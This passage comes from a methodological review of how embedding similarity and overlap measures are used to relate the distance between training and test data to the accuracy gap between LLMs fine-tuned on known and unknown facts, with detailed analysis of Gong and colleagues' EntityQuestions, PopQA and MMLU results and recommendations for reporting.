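Two questions can have similar embeddings without sharing any facts. "Where was Arve Furset born?" and "Where was Zijah Sokolović born?" are almost the same in wording and topic, but learning one answer does not reveal the other. Conversely, "Who founded Science of Mind?" and "Where was Ernest Holmes born?" both concern Holmes, who founded the movement, but their embeddings may be far apart because the first is about a religious movement and the second is about a birthplace.

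Overlap measures also don't account for question difficulty. A birthplace question about a film star and one about an obscure composer can be equally close to the training set, although the model is much more likely to answer the first correctly. If a near-domain test set contains more famous people than an in-domain one, accuracy may be higher on the near-domain set despite its lower overlap. The popularity of the test subjects can also change the size of the gap, as it did in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments.

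Similarity to the fine-tuning set also does not show what was in the model's pre-training data. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, measured similarity to pre-training data directly, using models whose training data is public. They collected edited versions of Wikipedia passages from standard reading tests, compared each with the article of the same title in the model's pre-training data, and kept the highest similarity. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, one model's accuracy was 71.1% when the similarity was above 0.9 and 12.5% when it was between 0.1 and 0.2. People's accuracy showed no consistent decline, so the edits had not simply made the questions unanswerable.

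The models in that study were given the passage, unlike in a closed-book test, and the researchers left out questions that a model could answer without it. The finding is still a warning for research on fine-tuning, because two test sets equally far from the fine-tuning questions can be at very different distances from the text on which the model originally trained.

### The choice of embedding model

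Similarity scores from different embedding models are not on a common scale. The models are trained mainly to rank the right text above the wrong ones, which is possible at almost any level of similarity. *LMAR* (2025) fine-tuned an embedding model to match questions with evidence, and on some datasets the average cosine similarity of correct pairs fell even as the rankings improved. Researchers who use similarity to make decisions therefore have to choose a new cut-off for each model. *Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights* (2026) used embeddings to find folklore motifs in the tales, with a cut-off of 0.32 for one model and 0.45 for another.

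Some embedding models also accept an instruction that describes the purpose of the comparison. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026) found that the instruction changes the similarity scores, so even two studies that use the same model may not be comparable.

Leaderboard rank is not a reliable guide to choosing an embedding model. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, turned rows of census data into sentences, embedded them with four highly ranked models, and trained classifiers on the results. The classifiers' performance on data from other US states did not match the embedding models' ranking. Census rows are very different from factual questions, but the same problem is likely to arise with them, because a leaderboard averages over tasks that may have little to do with topic overlap.

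The practical solution is to repeat the measurement with other embedding models. Wu and colleagues did so with three others and found the same downward trend in accuracy. Tieman and Markou repeated their analysis with two stronger models, and the direction of their main association did not change. Yax and colleagues used only one embedding model, which they list as a limitation, and Gong and colleagues also report only one. The scores were 0.86 and 0.82 for the two near-domain sets and 0.55 for MMLU, so another embedding model would probably still rank MMLU last but could easily reverse the order of the other two.

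### Counting shared words

The oldest alternative is to count the words that two questions share. A common version is Jaccard similarity, the number of words in both questions divided by the number of different words in either. It is transparent and needs no embedding model, but it does badly on templated questions:

| Pair of questions | Shared words | Different words in total | Jaccard similarity |
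|---|---|---|---|
| "Where was Arve Furset born?" and "Where was Zijah Sokolović born?" | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
| "Where was Zijah Sokolović born?" and "In what city was Zijah Sokolović born?" | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |

The two pairs have nearly equal scores, even though the questions in the second pair are about the same fact and those in the first are about unrelated facts. Ignoring common words would help, but it would also remove most of the information about the relation.

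Word counts are also poor at recognising subjects. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) tried to sort MMLU's high-school questions back into subjects such as biology and physics by similarity alone. Measures based on words and short phrases failed, while good embedding models did much better. All MMLU questions have the same format, which seems to reduce the mixing problem, so the differences between their embeddings seem to reflect the subject fairly well. Comparisons within one test are therefore easier to interpret than comparisons between EntityQuestions and MMLU.

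### Repeated questions and answers

For closed-book questions, asking whether training included the same fact or the same answer is often more useful. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, defined two kinds of overlap. A test question has *answer overlap* if one of its accepted answers is also an answer to some training question. It has *question overlap* if a training question paraphrases it and has the same answer. A program can find answer overlap after removing differences in capitals, articles and punctuation. Question overlap needs human judgement, so three experts checked 1,000 test questions from each of three datasets against training questions with similar answers.

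None of the datasets contained exact duplicates, but between 27.5% and 33.6% of the test questions had a paraphrase in the training set, and 58% to 72% had an answer that also appeared there. Most of the paraphrases differed by only a word or two. This overlap had a large effect on scores. The table gives exact-match accuracy on Natural Questions, in per cent, for two fine-tuned closed-book models and for a program that copies the answer of the most similar training question.

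| Method | All questions | Repeated question | Repeated answer only | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the nearest answer | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The copying program has no information beyond the training set, yet it matched BART. BART answered fewer than 1 in 100 questions correctly when there was neither kind of overlap, so nearly all of its apparent knowledge came from repetition. Lewis and colleagues point out that differences in difficulty may also explain some of the fall across the columns. Common answers such as countries are more likely to be repeated, so the questions without overlap probably have rarer and harder answers.

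Both checks would be useful for the near-domain tests. Because PopQA and EntityQuestions both draw on Wikidata, the same person's birthplace could be a training question in one and a test question in the other. Gong and colleagues describe their near-domain data as non-overlapping, but they do not say whether they compared people and answers or only the questions. Answer overlap could also differ between the known-tuned and unknown-tuned models, because they trained on different facts. If the known facts included more of the answers in a test set, that overlap would account for part of the factuality gap on that set, and a similarity score based on questions would not detect it.

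### Distances between whole domains

Machine-learning researchers studied the distance between domains long before they had sentence embeddings. *Domain Divergences* (Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) reviews their measures. Some, such as Jensen–Shannon divergence, compare word frequencies. Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero when every word is equally common in both sets and grows as the frequencies diverge. Other measures compare sets of embeddings in more detail than a comparison of their averages would.

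One of these trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier makes errors on a share ε of the examples, the proxy A-distance, as given in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), is

$$\hat d_A = 2(1 - 2\varepsilon).$$

The distance is 0 when the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5) and reaches its maximum of 2 when the classifier makes no errors. An advantage of this method is that the classifier finds the differences between datasets by itself, but these may not be differences in topic. A classifier could separate EntityQuestions from MMLU perfectly by checking for answer options. It could also separate EntityQuestions from PopQA by their templates, such as "Where was X born?" in one and "In what city was X born?" in the other. MMLU and PopQA would then both be at the maximum distance from the training set, EntityQuestions, even though PopQA is much closer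 to it in topic.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses a *kernel*, a function that gives the similarity of two examples. It adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. With the cosine of unit vectors as the kernel, this reduces to a formula in terms already familiar:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \|\bar a\|^2 + \|\bar b\|^2 - 2P = \|\bar a - \bar b\|^2.$$

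For the earlier example, it is 0.25 + 0.16 − 2 × 0.172 = 0.066, which is close to zero. MMD accounts for the similarity within each set, so unlike the mean pairwise cosine, it does not make two varied but similar sets look far apart. With this simple kernel, it still compares only the means, so it misses the same differences as the centroid cosine. Other kernels also detect differences in how the questions are spread out. With any kernel, MMD misses differences that the underlying representation does not capture, as *Knowledge Adaptation* (2017) notes.

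### Do overlap scores predict accuracy?

Most tests of overlap measures have used classification or reading comprehension rather than closed-book questions, with mixed results. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues compared 12 measures in 130 cases where a model moved to a new domain. The more elaborate embedding-based measures best predicted the fall in performance, but simple comparisons of word frequencies were still competitive. The tasks were tagging parts of speech, finding names and classifying sentiment, which all depend heavily on vocabulary.

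Pokharel and Agrawal fine-tuned a small model on each of 12 datasets and tested it on that dataset and two others for the same task. Cosine similarity and Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one set would have to move to form the other, were each an acceptable guide to performance in 9 of the 12 cases. But each case included only three test sets. Some models did better on a dataset they weren't trained on. One trained on CommonsenseQA scored 49% on its own test set and 84% on another multiple-choice set, which was presumably easier.

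Another odd result of theirs shows that accuracy after a shift can be misleading. A model trained on IMDb film reviews scored 87% on Yelp reviews of businesses but only 17% on SST2, another set of film reviews. Guessing between two balanced labels would give about 50%, so the low score suggests that the model could recognise the sentiment but that the labels were reversed between the two datasets. Models trained on SST2 failed on the other sets in the same way. Measures of topic overlap don't detect reversed labels, so they could not have predicted this result.

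*Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023) split the distance into separate parts for vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning. This predicted a model's accuracy on new datasets with 48% less error than a popular embedding distance, though the embedding distance was better at ranking individual examples. The improvement on whole datasets fits the problems described above, because a single number for a dataset merges differences that may have opposite effects.

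Ranking domains is harder than finding an overall correlation. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, tried to rank 15 US cities and 15 product types by a classifier's accuracy on each. Estimates based on drift were often unstable, and large language models asked to predict the classifier's errors gave better rankings. The study's embedding baseline was weak because it compared the text of the labels rather than the tweets or reviews. In general, rankings were more reliable when the true differences in accuracy were larger. Small differences in overlap, such as 0.86 against 0.82, are therefore a poor basis for predicting which test set will have the larger gap.

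*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that an overlap score does not carry over from one kind of shift to another. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned models on prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models, then tested them on prompts from a later period, different types of user or another place. For each test, they also trained a comparison model on prompts from the same source as the test. They measured overlap with MAUVE, which sorts embeddings into clusters and compares how common each cluster is in the two sets. Identical sets score 1, and random samples of their data scored 0.96.

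| Type of shift | MAUVE similarity | Tests lost to the comparison model | Tests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Different place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

As the time between training and test prompts grew, overlap fell and the models lost more often, so the overlap score was useful for predicting losses within that kind of shift. It was not useful for comparing different kinds of shift. Prompts from other types of user were more similar to the training prompts than later prompts were, but the models lost twice as often on them. Prompts from other places had almost no overlap by this measure, but the models did hardly any worse on them. The test design may explain part of this, because the comparison model in the tests over time had also trained on prompts from the earlier months, so the two models had much more in common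 than in the other tests.

Seegmiller and Preum took their embeddings from the language model itself to avoid relying on a separate embedding model's measure of similarity, but the problem remained. For factual questions, this implies that the scores don't justify fitting one curve through all three distances, because moving from EntityQuestions to PopQA is a different kind of shift from moving to MMLU. A sounder test would keep the format fixed and vary only the topic.

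### What to report

The overlap check in *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) is a good model to follow. For each of 110 test questions, the researchers found the most similar of 174 training questions under four different measures, at least three of them based on shared words. They stated a cut-off of 0.8 for near-duplicates and reported that no question reached it. (The same cut-off is stricter for some measures than for others, so it would have been better to set one for each.) Their aim was to rule out leaked answers. A study of accuracy at different distances needs to state somewhat more:

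1. The exact texts compared, including whether they contain instructions or answer options, and whether the reference set is the training set itself. If two models trained on different questions, each needs its own score.
2. The embedding model, any instruction given to it, its length limit and the number of texts cut short.
3. The formula for combining the vectors, with *k* and the size of the training set for a nearest-neighbour distance.
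4. Scores for comparison, above all the score of new questions on the training relations and the score of unrelated questions in the same format.
5. The spread of distances within each test set, since an average can hide a group of questions that are nearly identical to training questions.
6. The share of test questions whose subject, answer or complete fact also appears in training.
7. The same results from at least one other embedding model.

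Most of this takes a few lines of text to report and very little computing time compared with fine-tuning. The comparison scores deserve priority because the meaning of an overlap score depends on them. If new in-domain questions score 0.88 and unrelated questions in the same format score 0.80, then 0.86 is a high overlap and 0.82 is a low one. If the unrelated questions score 0.20 instead, 0.86 and 0.82 are practically the same.

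## The factuality gap at three distances from the training data

In the experiments by Gong and colleagues, the factuality gap averaged about 12 points on the training relations, half as much on other relations and on PopQA, and zero on MMLU. These results fit their conclusion that the gap shrinks with distance from the training data, but differences between the datasets and prompts could also explain them. PopQA and MMLU show smaller gaps even for models trained on those same datasets, and the MMLU test probably used a different kind of prompt from the others.

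### The four models and their scores

The experiment used two open models of similar size, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-v0.3. Each comes in a base version and an instruct version, which its developer has trained to follow instructions. The known-tuned and unknown-tuned copies of each model were trained with identical settings on equal numbers of facts, between 28,337 and 31,335. At test time, each model answered by greedy decoding in at most ten tokens, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer.

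Each cell below gives the known-tuned model's accuracy, then the unknown-tuned model's, in per cent, with the gap in percentage points in brackets. The gaps come from the unrounded accuracies. The column headings include each set's similarity to the in-domain questions.

At early stopping:

| Model | In-domain | Other relations (0.86) | PopQA (0.82) | MMLU (0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 40.3 / 28.3 (12.1) | 39.0 / 30.0 (9.0) | 32.6 / 28.2 (4.4) | 67.1 / 66.1 (0.9) |
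| Llama-Instruct | 39.2 / 28.8 (10.5) | 38.2 / 31.7 (6.5) | 27.5 / 19.0 (8.5) | 69.5 / 69.2 (0.3) |
| Mistral | 36.1 / 21.2 (14.9) | 34.8 / 32.2 (2.7) | 28.7 / 23.1 (5.6) | 63.0 / 62.6 (0.4) |
| Mistral-Instruct | 35.4 / 26.0 (9.4) | 34.2 / 30.4 (3.7) | 29.7 / 25.9 (3.8) | 60.7 / 62.3 (−1.5) |
| Average | 37.7 / 26.0 (11.7) | 36.6 / 31.1 (5.5) | 29.6 / 24.0 (5.6) | 65.1 / 65.1 (0.0) |

At convergence:

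| Model | In-domain | Other relations (0.86) | PopQA (0.82) | MMLU (0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 38.5 / 24.8 (13.7) | 36.6 / 28.9 (7.7) | 32.1 / 23.8 (8.3) | 67.1 / 66.7 (0.4) |
| Llama-Instruct | 37.7 / 25.0 (12.7) | 37.0 / 30.4 (6.6) | 25.5 / 19.4 (6.1) | 69.5 / 69.3 (0.2) |
| Mistral | 34.5 / 18.0 (16.5) | 33.0 / 23.7 (9.3) | 27.4 / 20.2 (7.2) | 63.5 / 62.5 (1.1) |
| Mistral-Instruct | 34.5 / 20.9 (13.6) | 32.4 / 24.1 (8.3) | 28.1 / 22.7 (5.3) | 60.7 / 62.5 (−1.8) |
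| Average | 36.3 / 22.2 (14.1) | 34.8 / 26.8 (8.0) | 28.2 / 21.5 (6.7) | 65.2 / 65.2 (0.0) |

The in-domain gap is consistent with other work. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) sorted EntityQuestions facts into five groups by how well a model already knew them, then fine-tuned five Llama models. Accuracy varied by more than 12% depending on which group a model was fine-tuned on.

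On average, the early-stopping gap is about half as large on the other relations as on the training relations, even though the two sets have very similar embeddings. The average gap is practically the same on the two near-domain sets, the other relations and PopQA. The gap is larger on PopQA in four of the eight comparisons and larger on the other relations in the other four, so the difference between 0.86 and 0.82 has no visible effect.

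Accuracy doesn't track how similar the questions are to the training data. The known-tuned Llama model scores 40% in-domain, 39% on other relations, 33% on PopQA and 67% on MMLU, so it does best on the least similar questions. MMLU questions are multiple-choice, and many cover standard textbook material, whereas many EntityQuestions subjects are obscure.

The gap is smaller on other relations mostly because the unknown-tuned models do better there. At early stopping, their average accuracy rises from 26.0% to 31.1%, while that of the known-tuned models falls from 37.7% to 36.6%. The increase is largest for the base Mistral model, whose unknown-tuned copy answered 21% of questions correctly on the relations it had trained on and 32% on those it had not.

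Unknown facts may mainly harm recall of the relations they belong to. Alternatively, the other relations may be easier, and the models tuned on known facts may have benefited from practice on the training relations. The original models' missing scores would help distinguish between these explanations. Gong and colleagues had already collected few-shot answers from all four original models to label the facts, so a baseline would have taken little extra work.

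When training continued to convergence, the accuracy of Mistral's unknown-tuned copy on the other relations fell from 32.2% to 23.7%, and the gap there grew from 2.7 points to 9.3. The average gap on those relations also grew, though the base Llama model's gap shrank from 9.0 points to 7.7.

Gong and colleagues also reported that instruct models have consistently smaller gaps than base models. In-domain, this holds for the models they trained on EntityQuestions but not for those they trained on PopQA. It doesn't always hold under distribution shift either. At early stopping, Llama-Instruct trained on EntityQuestions had nearly twice the base model's gap on PopQA.

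### The same tests with closer training data

Testing whether distance causes the gap to shrink requires keeping the test questions the same and changing only the training data. Gong and colleagues do not make this comparison, but their paper contains most of the results needed for it. They also fine-tuned known and unknown copies on PopQA and on MMLU, and tested each pair on held-out questions from the same dataset. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, averaged over four models.

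| Test questions | Trained on the same dataset, early stopping | Trained on EntityQuestions, early stopping | Trained on the same dataset, convergence | Trained on EntityQuestions, convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 6.1 | 5.6 | 9.9 | 6.7 |
| MMLU | 3.5 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 0.0 |

The PopQA row uses the same 2,858 questions throughout. At early stopping, the gap is 6.1 points for models trained on PopQA and 5.6 for models trained on EntityQuestions, so the extra distance reduced it by only half a point. Distance therefore doesn't explain all of the fall from 11.7 points to 5.6 among the EntityQuestions models.

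At convergence, distance from the training data seems to matter more. The factuality gap on PopQA is 7.4 points smaller than the in-domain gap on EntityQuestions, and training the models on PopQA instead reduces this difference by 3.2 points.

This comparison has weaknesses too. The PopQA models were trained on about 3,500 facts per copy, roughly a ninth as many as the others, and their labels came from three prompts instead of ten. The Mistral models were also trained at a lower learning rate. A larger and better-labelled PopQA training set might have produced a wider gap, and distance would then explain more of the fall. Still, a gap can be small because of the questions or the training set, and comparing different test sets cannot rule that out.

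The MMLU row is harder to interpret because the models trained on MMLU answered 1,531 validation questions instead of the 2,850 questions in the far-domain set, and their accuracy was suspiciously low.

### How much of the pattern could be noise

Each accuracy has a standard error of roughly one point, because the test sets contain only 2,000 to 3,000 questions. The error of a gap depends on how often the two models disagree. If exactly one of them is right on a share *d* of the *n* questions, and the gap as a fraction is *g*, the standard error is

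$$\sqrt{\frac{d - g^2}{n}}.$$

If the two Llama copies disagree in this way on 30% of the in-domain questions, the standard error of their 12-point gap is about 1.2 points, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. Sampling error matters more on MMLU, where the unknown-tuned copy of Mistral-Instruct leads by 1.8 points at convergence. That lead is about three standard errors if the copies disagree on 10% of the questions, but fewer than two if they disagree on 30%. The paper does not report how often the copies disagree, so it is unclear whether training on known facts slightly harmed this model.

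The formula accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test questions. A new training run with a different random order or a different sample of facts would also give a somewhat different gap, and Gong and colleagues report only one run for each model. Having four models helps, but their results aren't independent, because they answered the same questions and each instruct model was trained from its base model.

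There are also too few distances to trace a curve, since two of the three shifted sets have nearly the same similarity to the training data and nearly the same average gap. The results fit a steady decline, but they also fit a sudden drop outside the training relations, with a separate explanation for MMLU.

### Did fine-tuning affect MMLU at all?

Published scores for the original models give an indication of whether fine-tuning changed the MMLU scores themselves, which the zero gap doesn't show. The table compares these published scores with the range of scores for the four fine-tuned copies of each model (known and unknown, at early stopping and at convergence). All scores are percentages, and the published ones are for prompts with five solved examples.

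| Model | Original model, published | Copies tuned on EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 66.7 | 66.1–67.1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 69.4 | 69.2–69.5 |
| Mistral | 63.7 | 62.5–63.5 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 62.6 | 60.7–62.5 |

The Llama scores come from the model card for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*. Meta's average, like the far-domain test's, gives all 57 subjects equal weight. The Mistral-Instruct score is from Hugging Face's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3*. The base Mistral score is from *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) and may be for an earlier version of the model.

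Twelve of the 16 fine-tuned copies are within one point of the published score, and the other four are within two. Differences this small mean little, because scores from different sources can vary by a similar amount. For example, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 61.1% for Mistral 7B in a table of fine-tuned models, 1.5 points below Hugging Face's figure for the instruct version.

Training time also had almost no effect on MMLU scores. Between early stopping and convergence, no model's score changed by more than 0.6 points, while the models fine-tuned on unknown facts lost 3 to 5 points on in-domain questions. Fine-tuning on EntityQuestions most likely left MMLU performance almost unchanged, whichever facts the training set contained.

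This is reassuring for a developer who worries that a narrow training set will ruin a model's general abilities. But it is a weaker result than the headline one. The choice of training facts made no difference to MMLU scores because fine-tuning barely changed them.

*Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports a similar contrast when comparing ways of matching the training data to what a model has already learned. The choice of method changed factuality scores by 10 to 42 points but general benchmark scores by only about 1 point.

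A harsher training method can lower MMLU scores. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on up to 3,000 facts it did not know. They used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. The original model scored 67.7% on MMLU, and the fine-tuned models scored between about 61.5% and 68.2%.

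MMLU scores fell most when the researchers added ten paraphrases or ten well-known facts for every unknown one. Adding known facts therefore did not prevent the drop in this experiment, and the amount of training may have mattered more than its content. Some of the models were also badly overfitted. One, trained on only ten unknown facts, gave the same answer, the French town of Alençon, 9,393 times. Whether MMLU scores fall thus depends on the training method as well as on how far the questions are from the training topics.

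### Recalling an answer and recognising one

The most obvious possible explanation for the missing gap is the difference in format between MMLU and EntityQuestions. EntityQuestions requires the model to produce a name, while MMLU only requires it to pick the correct answer from the choices given.

*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) gives three possible reasons why a model answers fewer closed-book questions correctly after fine-tuning. It may have lost the fact, it may still recognise the answer but fail to produce it, or it may phrase the answer in a way that is scored as wrong. Only losing the fact would necessarily lower its score on a multiple-choice test. If fine-tuning on unknown facts mostly damages the model's ability to produce answers, the gap would largely disappear on multiple-choice questions, even if the topic were still birthplaces.

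Gong and colleagues tested familiar topics only with open questions and distant topics only with multiple-choice questions. Testing the other two combinations would settle whether format or topic explains the result. One test would turn the in-domain questions into multiple-choice items, with the correct birthplace among three plausible wrong ones. The other would ask MMLU's factual questions without the options, so that the model has to describe bromine, for example, in its own words. Format would be the better explanation if the gap vanished on the multiple-choice birthplace questions, and topic would be if it vanished on the open chemistry questions.

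Guessing has a smaller effect, because it would shrink a gap of 11.7 points only to nearly 9.

MMLU's calculation questions also dilute any gap, because a better memory for facts does not help with them. Reporting a separate score for fact-heavy subjects, such as history and geography, would show whether a gap remains there. The score would have to combine several subjects, because 50 questions from each are too few to compare subjects individually.

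### The low scores after training on MMLU

The models that Gong and colleagues trained on MMLU scored between 26% and 37% on it without examples in the prompt, while those they trained on EntityQuestions scored between 61% and 70%. This is surprising, because training on MMLU questions should not make models score about half as well on MMLU. By contrast, *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning* reports that Llama 3 and Mistral models trained on 1,439 MMLU questions for six epochs scored 65.6% and 61.4% on the test questions, also without examples in the prompt.

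The scoring rules are a likely cause. Gong and colleagues told these models to answer in the form "Choice:content", cut the answer off after ten tokens and required an exact match. A short answer such as "C:2" fits within that limit, but many MMLU options are whole clauses. If the reference answer included the option's full text, a model that chose correctly would still fail whenever that text was too long. A model might also fail for giving only the letter.

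Scores can change this much because of answer format alone. *Fragments to Facts* (2025), a study of attacks that infer pieces of a model's training data, measured 41% on MMLU for an untuned Llama 3 model of the same size, for which Meta reports 66.7%. In business ethics, the untuned model scored 24%, about the same as random guessing. After ten epochs of fine-tuning for the attack experiments, it scored 57% overall and 58% in business ethics. The researchers attributed most of the improvement to the model following the answer format more strictly.

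Gong and colleagues do not describe the prompt for the far-domain test, but the scores suggest that it included the usual five solved examples. The EntityQuestions models closely matched the published scores of the original models, which they would hardly have done in the strict format without examples that produced the low scores. The in-domain and near-domain tests included no examples. If so, the move from EntityQuestions to MMLU changed the prompt as well as the topic, and their own results show that few-shot prompts can shrink the gap even when the topic stays the same.

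### Few-shot and reasoning prompts

In the prompting tests, the researchers put four example questions with their answers before each in-domain question. One version used examples that the original model could answer correctly, and another used examples that it could not. A third version used examples it could answer and added to each a short analysis of the person or place in the question, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. This is chain-of-thought prompting, which encourages the model to write its own analysis before answering. The table gives the average in-domain gap, in percentage points, for the four models trained on EntityQuestions.

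| Prompt | Early stopping | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 11.7 | 14.1 |
| Four unknown examples | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| Four known examples | 1.4 | 7.2 |
| Four known examples with reasoning | 0.7 | 3.5 |

For the base Llama model at early stopping, adding reasoning examples to the prompt cut the gap from 12.1 points to 1.9. Accuracy rose from 40.3% to 43.5% for the copy tuned on known facts, and from 28.3% to 41.6% for the copy tuned on unknown facts. With the examples, the copy tuned on unknown facts did slightly better than the other copy did without them. The prompt didn't contain the answers, so the copy tuned on unknown facts must have kept most of the facts it seemed to have lost.

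The remaining gap is larger at convergence, which could mean that long training damages some facts so much that a prompt can't recover them. It could also mean that long training established the models' new behavior too strongly for four examples to change it.

The gap narrowed partly because the known-tuned models got worse, which a developer would not regard as an improvement. For base Mistral at early stopping, four known examples without reasoning turned the known-tuned copy's 14.9-point lead into a 0.3-point lead for the unknown-tuned copy. The unknown-tuned copy gained 10.6 points, and the known-tuned copy lost 4.7.

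The method also favoured the unknown-tuned models. For each test, the researchers tried three sets of examples and reported both models' scores on the set where the unknown-tuned model did best. If the three scores differ only by chance, the best will on average be 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The reported gap would therefore shrink by about 1.7 points if the choice of examples gave the unknown-tuned model's score a standard deviation of 2 points and had no matching effect on the other model.

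That is far too little to explain a fall of 10 points, but it makes the small remaining differences uncertain. The gaps of 1.9 and 0.7 points, for example, may not really be that close to zero.

The examples in the prompt came from the known training facts. The known-tuned model had already trained on these facts, so the prompt gave it little new information, while the unknown-tuned model had not trained on any of them. Examples from a separate set of questions would have made the comparison fairer.

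Prompting had an equally strong effect on the models trained and tested on PopQA. With reasoning examples, their average gap fell from 6.1 points to −0.1 at early stopping, and from 9.9 to 0.9 at convergence. The models trained on MMLU behaved differently. This table gives their gaps, in percentage points, without examples and with the best-performing type of prompt.

| Model trained on MMLU | Early stopping, no examples | Early stopping, with examples | Convergence, no examples | Convergence, with examples |
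|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2.6 | 12.8 | 3.2 | 13.3 |
| Llama-Instruct | 2.3 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Mistral | 7.5 | 3.1 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 1.8 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 0.9 |

At early stopping, the gap widened for three models and narrowed for base Mistral. At convergence, it widened for both Llama models and narrowed for both Mistral models. Gong and colleagues suggest that MMLU's complex and varied questions may be responsible, and acknowledge that their theory does not fully explain the results.

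The base Llama results suggest, more simply, that the examples revealed an existing gap. Without examples, both copies scored about 35%, probably because they had trouble with the answer format. With three examples, the known-tuned copy reached 67.6%, close to the original model's published 66.7%, while the unknown-tuned copy reached only 54.8%. Training on unknown exam questions had apparently lowered accuracy, but the format problem hid this when the prompt had no examples.

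Gong and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with artificial unknown facts. They inserted the characters "$&" into names, so that Caitlin Thomas became "C\$&aitl\$&in T\$&hom\$&as", and kept only the questions that the model could answer with the normal spelling but not the garbled one. At early stopping, a copy trained on normal names scored 83.1% and one trained on garbled names scored 44.7%. An instruction to remove the special characters before answering raised these scores to 86.7% and 84.1%.

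This is further evidence that fine-tuning had not erased the facts. But the questions for each copy used the same kind of names as its training set, so one copy's test was harder than the other's. The 38-point difference is therefore not a factuality gap in the sense used for the other models, and it is unsurprising that a prompt explaining how to undo the garbling removes most of it.

### Rephrased questions

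Gong and colleagues had a GPT-4 model make minor, moderate and radical changes to the wording of the 2,000 in-domain questions while keeping the facts the same. They then tested the base Llama models trained on EntityQuestions. Accuracy fell in all three cases, but the gap remained large.

Rewriting a question changes its embedding, so this is a small test of the link between similarity and the gap. The gap apparently persists when a question is worded differently from the training template, as long as it still asks about a training relation. The test would have been much more useful if the researchers had reported similarity scores for the rewritten questions. If the radical versions had scored below 0.82 and still shown a gap of 10 points, embedding similarity could not be what determines the gap.

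The result also makes the PopQA score more puzzling, because about a quarter of PopQA's relations also appear in the training data. If wording matters little, the gap on questions about those relations should be close to the in-domain gap, and the gap on the rest should be below the 5.6-point average. The paper does not break down the PopQA score by relation, but anyone with the models' answers could do so in minutes.

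### Fixing the prompt before comparing gaps

The factuality gap between the same two models on the same questions can be 12 points or 2, depending on the prompt. Gaps at different distances from the training data are therefore comparable only if the prompt stays the same. If the MMLU test used solved examples, part of the fall from the in-domain gap to zero came from the examples rather than the distance.

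The in-domain results give a rough idea of how large that part could be. At early stopping, four known examples alone reduced the average gap from 11.7 points to 1.4, leaving 1.4 points that the change of topic and format could have removed. At convergence, they reduced the gap from 14.1 points to 7.2. The prompt could therefore account for nearly nine-tenths of the fall at early stopping and about half at convergence. These are probably overestimates, because the in-domain examples were the ones that suited the unknown-tuned model best, while standard MMLU examples are the same for every model.

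The near-domain tests probably had no examples either, and if so, their results do not have this problem. Their gaps of 5 to 8 points are therefore better evidence about distance than the gap of zero on MMLU.

Choosing the prompt after seeing the scores can also bias the measured gap. The gap will be too small if researchers pick the prompt that works best for the unknown-tuned model, and too large if they pick the one that works best for the known-tuned model. If they choose a prompt separately for each test set, the bias can differ between distances and create a false trend. Researchers can avoid these problems by choosing prompts on separate validation questions, using the same number of examples at every distance, and reporting the gap for each prompt instead of only the best one.

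Few-shot prompts are better for finding out which facts a model still holds, because they reduce problems with format, but bare questions are closer to what most users type. Gong and colleagues make a similar point about research on choosing training data, which often relies on few-shot tests. In their experiment, models trained on 561 PopQA questions did about as well as models trained on all 11,409 once both had examples in the prompt. A few-shot test can therefore make a harmful training set look almost as good as a safe one, so a developer whose users ask bare questions should compare training sets on bare questions too.

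## Accuracy on relations and domains absent from training

Gong and colleagues found that the factuality gap roughly halves on relations outside the training set, but their test sets may also differ in difficulty. Other studies changed only the relation or topic and kept the form of the questions nearly constant. They all found that both the benefit of fine-tuning on known facts and the harm of fine-tuning on unknown ones are weaker away from the training topics.

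### Seven unseen relations

Gekhman and colleagues drew 12 of the 24 EntityQuestions relations at random for training and reserved the other 12 for testing. They dropped five of the reserved relations because they were too similar to the training ones. Location had the same template as a training relation, "Where is [E] located?", and place of death was too close to place of birth. The other three they dropped were occupation, playing position and headquarters. The remaining seven relations ask who owns, wrote, produced, created, performed or founded something, or which language it was written in.

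The test still included "Who founded [E]?" although the training set included "Where was [E] founded?", so the results describe accuracy only on relations similar to those in training.

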